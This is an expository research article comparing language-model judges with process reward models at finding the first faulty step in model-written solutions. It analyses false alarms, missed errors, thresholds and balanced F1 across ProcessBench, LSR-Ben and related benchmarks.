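# False alarms and missed errors: how language-model judges and process reward models differ in checking reasoning, and whether they can be combined

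## The task of finding the first wrong step, and two kinds of verifier

Language models solve problems in mathematics, science and logic by writing out their working step by step, and the working can be wrong even when the answer is right. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked mathematicians to check solutions written by language models. Among solutions with the right answer, the mathematicians found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and in 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. A verifier is a model that reads such working and reports whether it is correct. Two kinds are in common use. A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained further on steps with labels such as "right" and "wrong" so that it can score each new step. A language-model judge is a general language model without that training,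 which the user asks to look for errors in a solution and write an assessment.

People use verifiers to choose among candidate answers, to supply rewards in training, and to help human readers check work. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used their PRM to rank many attempts at each of 500 competition problems, and the top-ranked attempt was right 78.2% of the time. In training, verifiers are needed most when there is no short answer to compare against, as with the proofs that Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected from recent olympiads in *Hard2Verify*. A human reader may find a judge's written explanation as useful as its verdict.

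Whether combining the two kinds of verifier would improve results depends on how their mistakes differ. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, reported that judges as a group more often object to correct steps, while PRMs as a group more often overlook real errors, though some models of each kind don't fit the pattern. Evaluating this claim requires an exact definition of a mistake, which is less settled than it seems.

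### One solution, four verdicts

Here is an invented problem. A shop sells pens at 3 dollars each and takes 20% off the whole of any order of more than ten pens. Anna buys 12 pens and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? A model writes:

1. Twelve pens at 3 dollars each cost 36 dollars.
2. Twelve is more than ten, so the shop takes 20% off.
3. Twenty per cent of 36 dollars is 7.20 dollars, so Anna pays 36 − 7.20 = 29.80 dollars.
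4. Her change is 50 − 29.80 = 20.20 dollars.
5. Anna gets 20.20 dollars back.

The subtraction in step 3 is wrong, since Anna pays 28.80 dollars and should get 21.20 dollars back. A verifier that returns "step 3" is correct. Returning "no error" is a miss. Returning "step 2" is an early flag, because the verifier has stopped at a sound step before reaching the error. This could happen if it treated the discount as covering only the eleventh and twelfth pens.

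Now suppose someone repairs step 3 and carries the right figure through to the end. Nothing is wrong any more, and a verifier that still objects to step 2 has raised a false alarm. (An early flag is a false alarm too, if one looks only at the single step. It gets its own name because it happens on a solution that deserves rejection, so a user who sees only "accept" or "reject" will never notice it.)

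"Step 4" is hard to classify because the verifier rejects a bad solution but lets the real error through. Sun and colleagues count late answers as misses. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, count them separately. They gave eight judges physics solutions by frontier models, 107 of which contained an error. Without a reference answer, the judges flagged a step too early in 14.7% of cases, flagged one too late in 20.9%, and named no step in 38.3%, which leaves about 26% exactly right. The miss rate is 38% if it includes only cases where the judge named no step, and 59% if it also includes late answers.

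### The first-error task

Zheng and colleagues turned this into a standard test. The verifier receives a problem and a solution split into steps s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, and must return the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Counting starts from zero, so the right answer for the pens problem is 2. Sun and colleagues adopted the task, as did Pandit and colleagues.

The task stops at the first error because there is no agreed way to label the steps after it. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a step finds x = 2 where x should be 3, and the algebra that follows is valid but uses the wrong number. Step 4 of the pen solution has the same problem, since it subtracts correctly but gets a wrong result. Researchers who do label later steps follow different rules. *AutoPRM* (2024) counts every step from the first significant error onward as incorrect. Pandit and colleagues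 fail any step that derives from an earlier mistake. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, passes a later step if that step corrects the earlier error or does not depend on it. All three rules would fail step 4. But if the model had followed step 3 with the harmless remark that Anna is holding a 50-dollar note, only the *AutoPRM* rule would fail that remark.

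Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by ending the labelling of each solution at the first wrong step. They did this for other reasons, to reduce the labelling work and to make a cleaner comparison with models that learn only whether the final answer was right. The comparison is cleaner because the labels on a wrong solution then add only the location of its first mistake.

Benchmarks that ask for the first error differ in what they count as an error. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification if it undermines the solution's validity. Pandit and colleagues are stricter, giving no credit for "X follows from Y" unless the solution properly supports Y. Yeadon and colleagues accept a plausible claim without support, but count a false remark as an error even if nothing depends on it. The same complaint that a step is not justified may therefore be correct on one benchmark and a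 false alarm on another.

Human readers also disagree about where an error is. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators marked 18 solutions. Any two of them agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if a difference of one step counted as agreement. Zheng and colleagues required three experts out of at most five to agree on each solution, and discarded about 30% of the solutions in the process. The remaining labels are more trustworthy as a result, but the remaining errors are probably easier to find. When a verifier flags an error one step before the labelled step, another panel of readers would sometimes have agreed with the verifier.

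### How a PRM reaches a verdict

A process reward model (PRM) reads the problem and the whole solution in one pass. Lightman and colleagues' PRM predicts the probability that each step is correct after the step's last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Zheng and colleagues built a PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematical language model. They replaced the layer that picks the next word with one that has two outputs, correct and incorrect, and read those outputs at the line break that ends each step. PRMs of this kind do not write explanations for their judgments.

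Some PRMs give a yes or no for each step. Others give only a score, so someone has to choose a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. The first step below the threshold is the PRM's answer to the first-error task. The threshold sets how strict the PRM is, so the same scores can lead to different answers. Suppose a PRM gives the five pen steps the scores 0.97, 0.91, 0.22, 0.35 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 gives step 3, which is correct. A threshold of 0.95 gives step 2, which is an early flag, and a threshold of 0.2 flags no step, which is a miss.

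The choice of threshold is therefore part of any result about PRMs. Zheng and colleagues took the value that worked best on GSM8K and carried it over to the harder sets. Sun and colleagues chose one per subject, using 40 solutions from each, half of them flawed. How much can this matter? For Skywork-PRM-7B, one of the PRMs that output a number, Zheng and colleagues also looked up the best threshold for each problem set. On olympiad problems the better threshold raised the share of correct solutions that the PRM accepted from 31.9% to 48.1%, and the share of errors it located barely moved, from 17.9% to 18.9%. So a good part of its false alarms came from a threshold fitted to easier material. (Even at its best setting this PRM rejected more than half of the correct solutions, which is not what one would expect of a model that merely overlooks things.)

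### How a judge reaches a verdict

A judge works from a prompt. Sun and colleagues' prompt contains the problem, the solution with each step between numbered tags, and an instruction to critique the solution step by step and return the index of the earliest error, or −1 if there is none. The judge writes its critique as ordinary text and puts the index in a box at the end so that a program can extract it.

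One critique from Zheng and colleagues shows how a judge's written reasoning can explain an error. The problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The judge, a reasoning model named QwQ-32B-Preview, accepts the opening steps, then tests the claim with θ = 30°. The two sides have opposite signs, so the judge identifies that step as the first error. A PRM that catches the same error gives the step a low score, but the reader still has to work out why.

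Because a judge generates text, its verdict can change from one attempt to the next. Zheng and colleagues had each open model write eight critiques per solution and took the majority verdict. On olympiad problems, the majority verdict from QwQ-32B-Preview located 61.4% of the errors and passed 54.6% of the correct solutions. A single critique, written by always choosing the most likely next token, located 37.8% and passed 31.9%. How the question is asked also matters. Pandit and colleagues compared asking for the first wrong step directly with asking for a label on every step and reading the first error off the labels. On a score explained in the next paragraphs, labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model from ByteDance, from 45.2 to 33.6.

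A judge can also return a number. Yeadon and colleagues asked theirs for a probability, from 0 to 100, that the solution contained an error, along with the verdict, the step and a one-sentence reason. A user could set a threshold on that number, as with a PRM, so both kinds of verifier can have adjustable strictness.

### Balanced F1, and what "positive" means

Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions on which the verifier names exactly the right step, and *b* the share of correct solutions that it passes. The usual score on the first-error task is the harmonic mean of the two:

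balanced F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

Balanced F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays near the smaller of its two inputs. A verifier that accepts everything has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so its plain average is 0.5 but its balanced F1 is 0. Real models come close to this. Zheng and colleagues tested the small programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct as a judge on GSM8K, and it located 7.7% of the errors and passed 100% of the correct solutions. Its average is 53.9, but its balanced F1 is 2 × 7.7 × 100 / 107.7 = 14.3. Pandit and colleagues found a more extreme case in Llama-3.3-70B, with an average of 49.44 and a balanced F1 of 2.50, from which we can infer that it located about 1% of the errors and passed about 98% of the correct solutions.

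Balanced F1 is symmetrical in *a* and *b*, so an over-strict verifier and an over-lenient one can get similar scores. On the same GSM8K solutions, Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct located 42.5% of the errors and passed only 7.8% of the correct solutions, which gives it a balanced F1 of 13.1. The programming model, also a language-model judge, scored 14.3, although it rejects almost nothing and the Llama model rejects nearly everything. Readers need *a* and *b* separately to see which way a verifier errs, and even then *a* does not separate early flags from misses.

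Zheng and colleagues call the score "F1", but the ordinary F1 is a different quantity that combines precision and recall. Pandit and colleagues added "balanced" to the name to distinguish them. In their formula a "true positive" is correct work that the verifier accepts, so a false positive would be a real error that it accepts. Lightman and colleagues also label good steps "positive". For Sun and colleagues a positive is an error, so their "false positive" is an early flag and their "false negative" is a miss. Reading one paper's false-positive rate by another's definition can easily reverse the conclusion. The meanings of "false alarm" (correct work that a verifier calls wrong) and "miss" (a real error that it accepts) don't depend on which outcome is labelled positive.

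### How step mistakes add up

Suppose a verifier wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps, and its errors on different steps are independent. It accepts a correct solution of *n* steps only if it accepts every step, which has probability 0.98ⁿ. Solutions in *LSR-Ben* average 13.7 steps. For 14 steps the probability is 0.754, so the verifier rejects about 25% of correct solutions of that length. It rejects 10% at five steps, about the average for GSM8K, and 35% at 21 steps, the average for deductive logic in *LSR-Ben*. To reject no more than 5% of correct 14-step solutions, it would have to wrongly object to at most 0.37% of correct steps.

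False alarms also accumulate over the steps of a flawed solution. If the first error is at step 10, the verifier must first accept nine correct steps, and the probability that it wrongly flags one of them is 0.17.

The arithmetic also affects how a PRM scores a whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, so fourteen steps at 0.98 each score 0.75. A long, sound solution can therefore rank below a short, doubtful one. They also tried using the lowest step score, which does not penalize length in this way.

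Independence is a strong assumption, because slips may well cluster. For instance, a verifier might misread a notation and then object to every step that uses it. If the verifier slips on 2% of steps and each solution has 14 steps, the share of correct solutions rejected could be anywhere from 2%, if all the slips fall in the same few solutions, to 28%, if no solution contains more than one.

The calculation best fits a PRM with a threshold, which makes a separate decision at each step. A judge that reads the whole solution returns a single verdict. Yeadon and colleagues also showed judges one step at a time, hiding the later steps and rejecting the solution at any objection. They warn that false alarms accumulate with length under this procedure. Yet the two judges at the ends of their range wrongly rejected slightly fewer sound solutions this way than when they read them whole. The rate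 was 82% rather than 92% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 3% rather than 4% for Claude Fable 5. Perhaps their false alarms cluster in certain solutions, or perhaps a judge is more lenient when asked about only one step. These totals do not distinguish between the two explanations.

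## The study that reported opposite error patterns

Sun and colleagues published LSR-Ben in May 2026 and revised it later that year. It contains 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic, which earlier tests of step-by-step checking had mostly left out in favour of mathematics. The claim that judges and PRMs err in opposite directions is based on one part of the results, the mistakes that the best four verifiers of each kind made on solutions containing an error. The study also reports how often each verifier accepted correct solutions, and those figures partly contradict the claim.

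### The solutions and their labels

Four of the nine fields are sciences: biology, physics, chemistry and computer science. Their problems come from MMLU-Pro, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The other five fields are types of logical reasoning. In deductive problems (from FOLIO), the answer follows from the given premises by formal logic, without outside knowledge. In inductive problems (MIRAGE), the solver works out a rule that transforms one list of numbers into another. In analogical problems (AnaloBench), the solver picks which of four very short stories most resembles a given one. In abductive problems (CauseLogics), the solver looks for the deepest cause that would explain an observation. The mixed problems (LogiQA 2.0) may need several types of reasoning at once.

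Fifteen language models, ranging from the small Llama-3.2-3B to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, generated the solutions. Sun and colleagues rewrote the solutions in a uniform layout and kept the numbers of flawed and correct solutions close in every field, with 1,763 flawed and 1,832 correct overall. Some of the models also served as judges. This probably has little effect on the main results, because only one of the top four judges, Kimi K2, generated any of the solutions, and it generated just 249.

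At least two of three annotators agreed on each label. All three agreed less often on flawed solutions than on correct ones. In physics, they all agreed on 93.4% of the correct solutions and 79.9% of the flawed ones, and in biology they all agreed on only 69.6% of the flawed ones. In the remaining flawed biology solutions, nearly a third, one annotator disagreed with the label, and some of the early flags may be on steps that that annotator also rejected.

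### The verifiers and their settings

The first version of the study tested 11 PRMs and 11 judges. The revision added two PRMs, FoVer-Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL. It also updated two judges, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and from Google's Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Sun and colleagues gave every judge the same prompt and turned off thinking mode by default. In thinking mode, a model writes out long private reasoning before it answers. With the mode off, it can still reason in its critique. They ran each open judge three times and averaged the results, but ran the proprietary judges only once to save money. They did not take majority votes, which had helped some judges considerably in the tests by Zheng and colleagues.

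For PRMs that output a number, Sun and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest balanced F1 on the 40 solutions set aside in each field. Zheng and colleagues treated results with a separate threshold for each problem set as an upper bound on what a PRM could achieve. The PRM in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a fixed threshold of 0.5. Tuning by field should raise a PRM's balanced F1, but it can also change which kind of mistake the PRM makes.

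The judges did better on balanced F1. In the first version, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 60.5 over the nine fields, while the best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B from Alibaba's Qwen team, averaged 37.4. But the same two models scored almost equally on the mathematics problems of ProcessBench, at 81.6 and 78.3. Nearly all the PRMs were trained only on mathematics, so LSR-Ben mostly compares general models with PRMs working outside their training subject. This makes it hard to tell whether a difference comes from the type of verifier or from its training data.

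VersaPRM was the only PRM in the first version trained on more than mathematics, and it may also have seen some of LSR-Ben's science problems before. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that MMLU-Pro-CoT, a dataset of labelled solutions built by VersaPRM's developers, derives from MMLU-Pro. LSR-Ben takes its science problems from the same collection. No one has confirmed that VersaPRM had seen any of them. If it did, the benefit was uneven, since VersaPRM had the highest balanced F1 of any PRM in biology (44.3) but one of the lower ones in chemistry (22.4).

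### Results on flawed solutions

Sun and colleagues count late answers as misses, so early flags, misses and correct locations sum to 100%. Subtracting the published rates of early flags and misses from 100% gives the share of errors that each verifier located. The table lists the eight verifiers from the first version, with the averages from both versions. All figures are percentages of flawed solutions.

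| Verifier | Early flags | Misses | Located |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PRMs** | | | |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 34.4 | 41.2 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 12.9 | 69.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 16.6 | 56.7 | 26.7 |
| VersaPRM | 19.6 | 54.4 | 26.0 |
| Average, first version | 20.9 | 55.3 | 23.8 |
| Average, revision | 22.7 | 52.7 | 24.6 |
| **Judges** | | | |
| Kimi K2 | 22.4 | 35.8 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 46.0 |
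| GPT-5.2 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6 | 31.4 | 48.0 |
| Average, first version | 25.7 | 31.7 | 42.6 |
| Average, revision | 28.6 | 26.6 | 44.8 |

The study's appendix gives location rates for each field, which can be used to check the last column. Their average, weighted by the number of flawed solutions, is within 0.1 points of the figure obtained by subtraction for six of the eight verifiers. For the other two, the weighted average is 29.1% instead of 26.0% (VersaPRM) and 46.9% instead of 48.0% (Gemini 3 Flash). Neither difference is large enough to change the comparison.

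In the revision, the PRMs' miss rate is 26 percentage points higher than the judges', and the judges' rate of flagging too early is 6 points higher than the PRMs'. The claim that PRMs miss more errors therefore has much stronger support than the claim that judges flag too early more often. The gap in misses also does not depend on any single model. Universal-PRM-7B has the lowest miss rate of the four PRMs in the table, 41.2%, which is still higher than the 35.8% of Kimi K2, the judge that misses most.

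The gap in early flags depends much more on individual models. Universal-PRM-7B flags too early more often than any of the judges. Without it, the PRM average in the first version falls from 20.9% to 16.4%, and the gap grows from about 5 points to 9. Without GPT-5.2, the judges' average falls from 25.7% to 23.0%, and the gap shrinks to 2 points.

The same sensitivity appears when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash replace two of the four judges, a change that raised the judges' average rate of early flags by about 3 points and lowered their average miss rate by 5. If the rates for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed the same between versions, the two new judges must average about 33% early flags and 21% misses, compared with 27% and 31% for the models they replaced. GPT-5.5 appears to be stricter than GPT-5.2. On mixed, deductive and inductive problems, it located more errors but accepted fewer correct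 solutions. In deductive logic, for instance, it located 25.7% of the errors, up from 19.4%, and accepted 56% of the correct solutions, down from 68%.

Early flags also reduce misses, because a verifier that stops too early never reaches the real error. On the flawed solutions where the verifier did not stop too early, PRMs missed the error 68% of the time (52.7 out of 77.3) and judges 37% of the time (26.6 out of 71.4), using the revised averages. PRMs are therefore worse at recognizing these errors when they reach them, and their higher miss rate is not a side effect of stopping early less often.

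### Which errors each kind misses

Sun and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. These are the averages for the same eight verifiers in the first version, again in per cent:

| Type of error | PRMs: early flags | PRMs: misses | Judges: early flags | Judges: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 12.4 | 69.6 | 20.8 | 33.1 |
| Factual | 19.6 | 54.6 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Computational | 21.1 | 56.3 | 26.4 | 42.1 |
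| Logical | 22.0 | 53.2 | 26.9 | 30.4 |
| Other | 29.3 | 49.7 | 27.2 | 40.7 |

PRMs miss knowledge errors most often, while judges miss computational errors most often. The two kinds of verifier differ most on knowledge errors, by 36 points, compared with 14 points on computational errors. One would expect this of PRMs trained on mathematics, because their training data would have contained many arithmetic errors and very few factual errors in subjects such as biology.

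The judges varied widely around their average for computation. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 18.9% of the computational errors, while the other three judges missed between 47% and 55%. Universal-PRM-7B missed 41.9%, fewer than three of the four judges. If adding a PRM to a judge helps in these fields, it could plausibly do so by catching computational errors, though turning on thinking mode might also improve the judges' arithmetic.

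### False alarms on correct solutions

Only the error-free solutions can show which kind of verifier more often rejects correct work. Sun and colleagues report the share of these solutions that each verifier accepted in each field, but they compare judges and PRMs using only the flawed solutions.

Averaged over the nine fields with equal weight, the PRMs raised more false alarms on correct solutions than the judges did, by roughly ten percentage points, which is the reverse of the expected order. In the first version of the paper, the four judges accepted 75% of the correct solutions and the four PRMs accepted 65%. With the models used in the revision, the figures are about 73% and 62%.

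The same pattern holds across all 22 verifiers in the first version, where the judges accepted an average of 70% of the correct solutions and the PRMs 57%. But the range within each kind is far wider than the difference between these averages. Among PRMs, ReasonEval-34B accepted 24% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM800K-7B accepted 84%. Among judges, Gemma-3-12B accepted 32% and Llama-3.3-70B accepted 89%. The Llama judge also located only about 13% of the errors, so it clearly shows the behaviour that the study attributes to PRMs. Whether a verifier is a judge or a PRM is therefore a rather weak predictor of how often it will reject correct solutions.

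The next table combines the two halves of the data for the eight leading verifiers. The first column adds early flags and correct locations to give the share of flawed solutions that the verifier certainly rejected. The true share is higher because some misses are late answers, which also reject the solution.

| Verifier | Flawed solutions rejected, at least (%) | Correct solutions rejected (%) |
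|---|---|---|
| Universal-PRM-7B | 58.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 31.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 43.3 | 17.8 |
| VersaPRM | 45.6 | 50.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 64.2 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.0 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.5 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.6 | 11.5 |

On average, the judges reject more of the flawed solutions than the PRMs do (68% against 45%) and fewer of the correct ones (25% against 35%). They are therefore better at telling the two apart, not merely stricter, since a stricter checker would reject more of both. The rates for flawed solutions leave out late answers, which could narrow the judges' advantage because the PRMs have more misses that might be late answers. Late answers can't change the rates for correct solutions.

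The point is clearer in a comparison of two models that are about equally strict. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 78% of the correct solutions and GPT-5.2 accepted 76%. GPT-5.2 located more of the errors (35% against 18%), but it also had more early flags (34% against 13%).

A verifier that made false alarms at random would make more of them on correct solutions, which contain more sound steps to flag. The PRMs fit this pattern, flagging a step too early in 21% of flawed solutions and raising false alarms on 35% of correct ones. For the judges, the two rates are nearly the same, at 26% and 25%. Judges may often recognize that a solution has gone wrong but name a step slightly before the labelled one. Alternatively, flawed solutions may tend to begin with doubtful steps that the annotators let pass. Measuring the distance between the step the judge named and the labelled step would help to decide,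 since many small distances would favour the first explanation. If that explanation is right, some of the judges' "over-identification" comes from misplacing the error in solutions they were right to reject.

### The effect of tuned thresholds

The PRMs' false alarms on correct solutions may owe something to how Sun and colleagues set the thresholds. Balanced F1 depends on the share of errors located, *a*, and the share of correct solutions accepted, *b*. Its rate of change with respect to each is

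∂F/∂*a* = 2*b*² / (*a* + *b*)²  and  ∂F/∂*b* = 2*a*² / (*a* + *b*)²

so a small gain in *a* is worth (*b*/*a*)² times as much as an equal gain in *b*. Take a PRM that locates 20% of the errors and accepts 80% of the correct solutions, for a balanced F1 of 32. Here (*b*/*a*)² is 16. If a stricter threshold raised the located share by one point, to 21%, the acceptance rate could fall all the way to 67% before the score dropped below 32. For a verifier that finds few errors, then, choosing the threshold with the best balanced F1 rewards strictness, even when the extra strictness buys very little.

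The choice of threshold also rests on only 40 solutions in each field, so one or two solutions can decide which threshold is chosen. Half of the 40 are correct, and each of these changes the acceptance rate by five percentage points. A PRM that locates 20% of the errors will find about four in the other half.

Universal-PRM-7B accepted 82% of the correct solutions in physics and 11% in inductive logic. VersaPRM accepted 82% in computer science, 24% in physics and 10.5% in deductive logic. Badly fitted thresholds could produce swings like these, but so could differences between the problems in each field, and we can't separate the two causes using the published rates.

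Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was much steadier, accepting between 83% and 94% of the correct solutions in every field but one. Its average of 82% was higher than that of Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5.2, but it missed 57% of the errors. This PRM and its 7-billion-parameter version fit the description by Sun and colleagues well, since both let errors through and seldom reject correct solutions. The PRMs look strict as a group because Universal-PRM-7B and VersaPRM rejected about half of the correct solutions.

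The exception for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was inductive logic, where it accepted only 30.5%. All four leading PRMs did badly there, accepting between 11% and 48.5%, while the four judges accepted between 72% and 85%. Leaving that field out raises the PRMs' average acceptance from 65% to 69% and barely changes the judges' 75%, so the gap shrinks from about 10 points to 6. With four models on each side and wide variation among them, this gap is weak evidence that PRMs in general raise more false alarms. It is better evidence against the opposite view, that judges reject good work more often than PRMs do.

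### Low accuracy on flawed solutions, and thinking mode

Sun and colleagues also observe that both kinds of verifier are less accurate on flawed solutions than on correct ones, and conclude that both tend to under-identify errors. The "over-identification" they attribute to judges is relative to PRMs.

Part of this difference comes from the task. On a correct solution the verifier only has to report no error, but on a flawed one it must choose the right step from about fourteen. A judge that rejects a flawed solution but names the wrong step scores the same as one that accepts it. The judges rejected at least 68% of the flawed solutions, so their low accuracy on flawed work makes them look more lenient than they are. "Lenient" describes Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B more accurately, because it rejected far fewer of the flawed solutions before or at the error.

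All the judge results so far come from models with thinking mode off. Turning it on raised the average balanced F1 of GPT-5.5 from 50.1 to 58.9. In the first version, Qwen3-32B, an open model, rose from 36.7 to 45.4, while Gemini 3 Flash rose only from 60.5 to 61.1. Scores fell in some fields. On analogies, GPT-5.2 dropped from 52.1 to 42.3 and Gemini 3 Flash from 60.8 to 47.3. Sun and colleagues attribute these drops to the models overthinking problems that need only a comparison of surface meaning.

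LSR-Ben does not report early flags and misses for thinking mode, so it is unclear which mistakes became rarer. The error pattern it does report is for judges without thinking, but anyone who uses a judge on difficult reasoning would probably turn thinking on.

### The proposal to combine them

Sun and colleagues call the two error patterns complementary and suggest that researchers could exploit them to detect more errors, but they did not build or test a combination. The reported rates are not enough to calculate the gain from combining the two methods, because they do not show whether a PRM finds the errors that a judge misses. GPT-5.2 located 34.7% of the errors and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located 26.7%. Together they could have located as few as 34.7%, if the PRM found only errors that the judge also found, or as many as 61.4%, if they never located the same error.

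## Whether other benchmarks show the same pattern

Most of the PRMs in LSR-Ben were trained only on mathematics but were tested on biology, chemistry and logic. Four earlier benchmarks test PRMs more fairly, because three contain only mathematics and the fourth is nearly half mathematics. These benchmarks date from December 2024 to October 2025, so their judges are older than those in LSR-Ben, with GPT-5 among the newest. If judges generally raise more false alarms and PRMs generally miss more errors, the results of these benchmarks should show the same pattern.

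### Easy and hard problems

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues tested six PRMs and 19 judges on four sets of problems. The table shows results, in percentages, for the easiest set, GSM8K, and one of the two olympiad sets, OlympiadBench. The figures for open judges come from a vote over eight critiques.

| Verifier | GSM8K: errors located | GSM8K: correct solutions accepted | OlympiadBench: errors located | OlympiadBench: correct solutions accepted |
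|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PRMs** | | | | |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 32.4 | 91.7 | 15.0 | 71.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 24.2 | 98.4 | 10.1 | 51.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 82.9 | 17.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 53.1 | 95.3 | 35.7 | 87.3 |
| Average of all six | 42.6 | 89.8 | 17.1 | 51.7 |
| **Judges** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4 | 6.2 | 32.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.5 | 100.0 | 7.7 | 91.7 |
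| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.5 | 96.9 | 31.0 | 94.1 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 91.2 | 45.8 | 58.4 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 97.9 | 80.2 | 95.6 |
| Average of all 19 | 50.8 | 77.9 | 30.9 | 68.9 |

Some judges and some PRMs are strict, and others of each kind are lenient. On the olympiad problems, the judge Llama-3.3-70B and the PRM Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K both accept most correct solutions but locate only about a third of the errors. The judge Llama-3.1-8B and the PRM Skywork-PRM-7B both reject most correct solutions. The judge o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, does well at both accepting correct solutions and locating errors.

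The two Llama judges locate almost the same share of olympiad errors, although Llama-3.1-8B accepts only 1.5% of the correct solutions and the other judge accepts 94.1%. A judge that rejects nearly every solution will sometimes pick the right step by chance, and this is more likely here because many of the first errors are in the opening steps. Locating 32.4% of the errors is therefore poor evidence that Llama-3.1-8B can recognize one.

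On GSM8K, the PRMs on average locate fewer errors than the judges and raise fewer false alarms, which agrees with the claim from LSR-Ben. On OlympiadBench, which has harder problems, the PRMs still locate fewer errors but raise more false alarms, rejecting 48% of the correct solutions compared with the judges' 31%.

Even the agreement on GSM8K depends on four small judges (Meta-Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), which accept between 5% and 33% of the correct solutions. The other 15 judges accept 95% on average, more than the PRMs do.

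Larger models mostly avoid this kind of strictness. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of correct olympiad solutions accepted rises from 33.9% at 7 billion parameters to 78.8% at 14 billion and 95.9% at 32 billion. The share of errors located changes little, at 26.5%, 31.5% and 25.3%. But not all small judges are strict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which specialize in mathematics and programming, accept over 90% of the correct olympiad solutions and locate 7.7% and 2.1% of the errors, respectively.

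Harder problems also affected verifiers in different ways. From GSM8K to OlympiadBench, the share of errors that Llama-3.3-70B located fell by 41 points, while the share of correct solutions it accepted fell by only 3. For GPT-4o, the drops were 24 and 33 points. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B accepted nearly every correct GSM8K solution but rejected about half of the correct olympiad ones. So when problems are too hard for a verifier, it may miss errors, reject correct solutions, or do both, and its results on easy problems do not show which.

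### One base model in both roles

Most comparisons of a judge with a PRM involve two unrelated models. ProcessBench allows a closer comparison because Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as a judge and also trained a PRM from it, using PRM800K, a set of solutions with human-labeled steps.

The model located 7.7% of the olympiad errors as a judge and 35.7% as a PRM, while the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 91.7% to 87.3%. On the other three problem sets, the share of errors located also at least tripled, and acceptance fell by two to seven points. In this comparison, the judge missed more errors than the PRM. A larger base model did not close the gap, since Qwen2.5-Math-72B located only 19.5% of the olympiad errors as a judge.

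Llama 3.1 models show the opposite result. The two RLHFlow PRMs are built on Llama 3.1 and are the same size as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, the judge accepted 6.2% of the correct solutions, while the PRMs accepted 98.4% and 99.0%. The PRMs located 24.2% and 33.8% of the errors, while the judge located 44.4%. This matches the contrast Sun and colleagues describe, in which the judge rejects too many correct solutions and the PRMs miss errors.

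Training as a PRM made a very lenient model somewhat stricter and a very strict model much more lenient. The direction of the change depended on how strict the model was before, and probably also on the training data, because Skywork-PRM-7B is also built on Qwen2.5-Math but accepts only 31.9% of the correct olympiad solutions.

The comparison is uneven because the judges voted over eight critiques, while the PRMs read each solution once. Small mathematical models may also make poor judges because they learned to solve problems rather than review them. Still, with the base model held roughly constant, one judge-PRM pair follows the pattern in LSR-Ben and the other reverses it.

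### One critique or eight

A judge's mistakes also depend on how many critiques it writes. Zheng and colleagues found that voting helped QwQ-32B-Preview about as much on MATH, a problem set between GSM8K and the olympiad sets in difficulty, as it did on olympiad problems. On MATH, the model located 58.6% of the errors and accepted 54.2% of the correct solutions with a single critique. With a vote over eight critiques, it located 78.1% and accepted 79.3%.

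On the olympiad problems, 13 of the 17 open judges improved on both measures when a vote over eight critiques replaced a single critique. Some of the gain may come from sampling rather than voting, because the eight critiques were generated with random sampling and the single critique was not.

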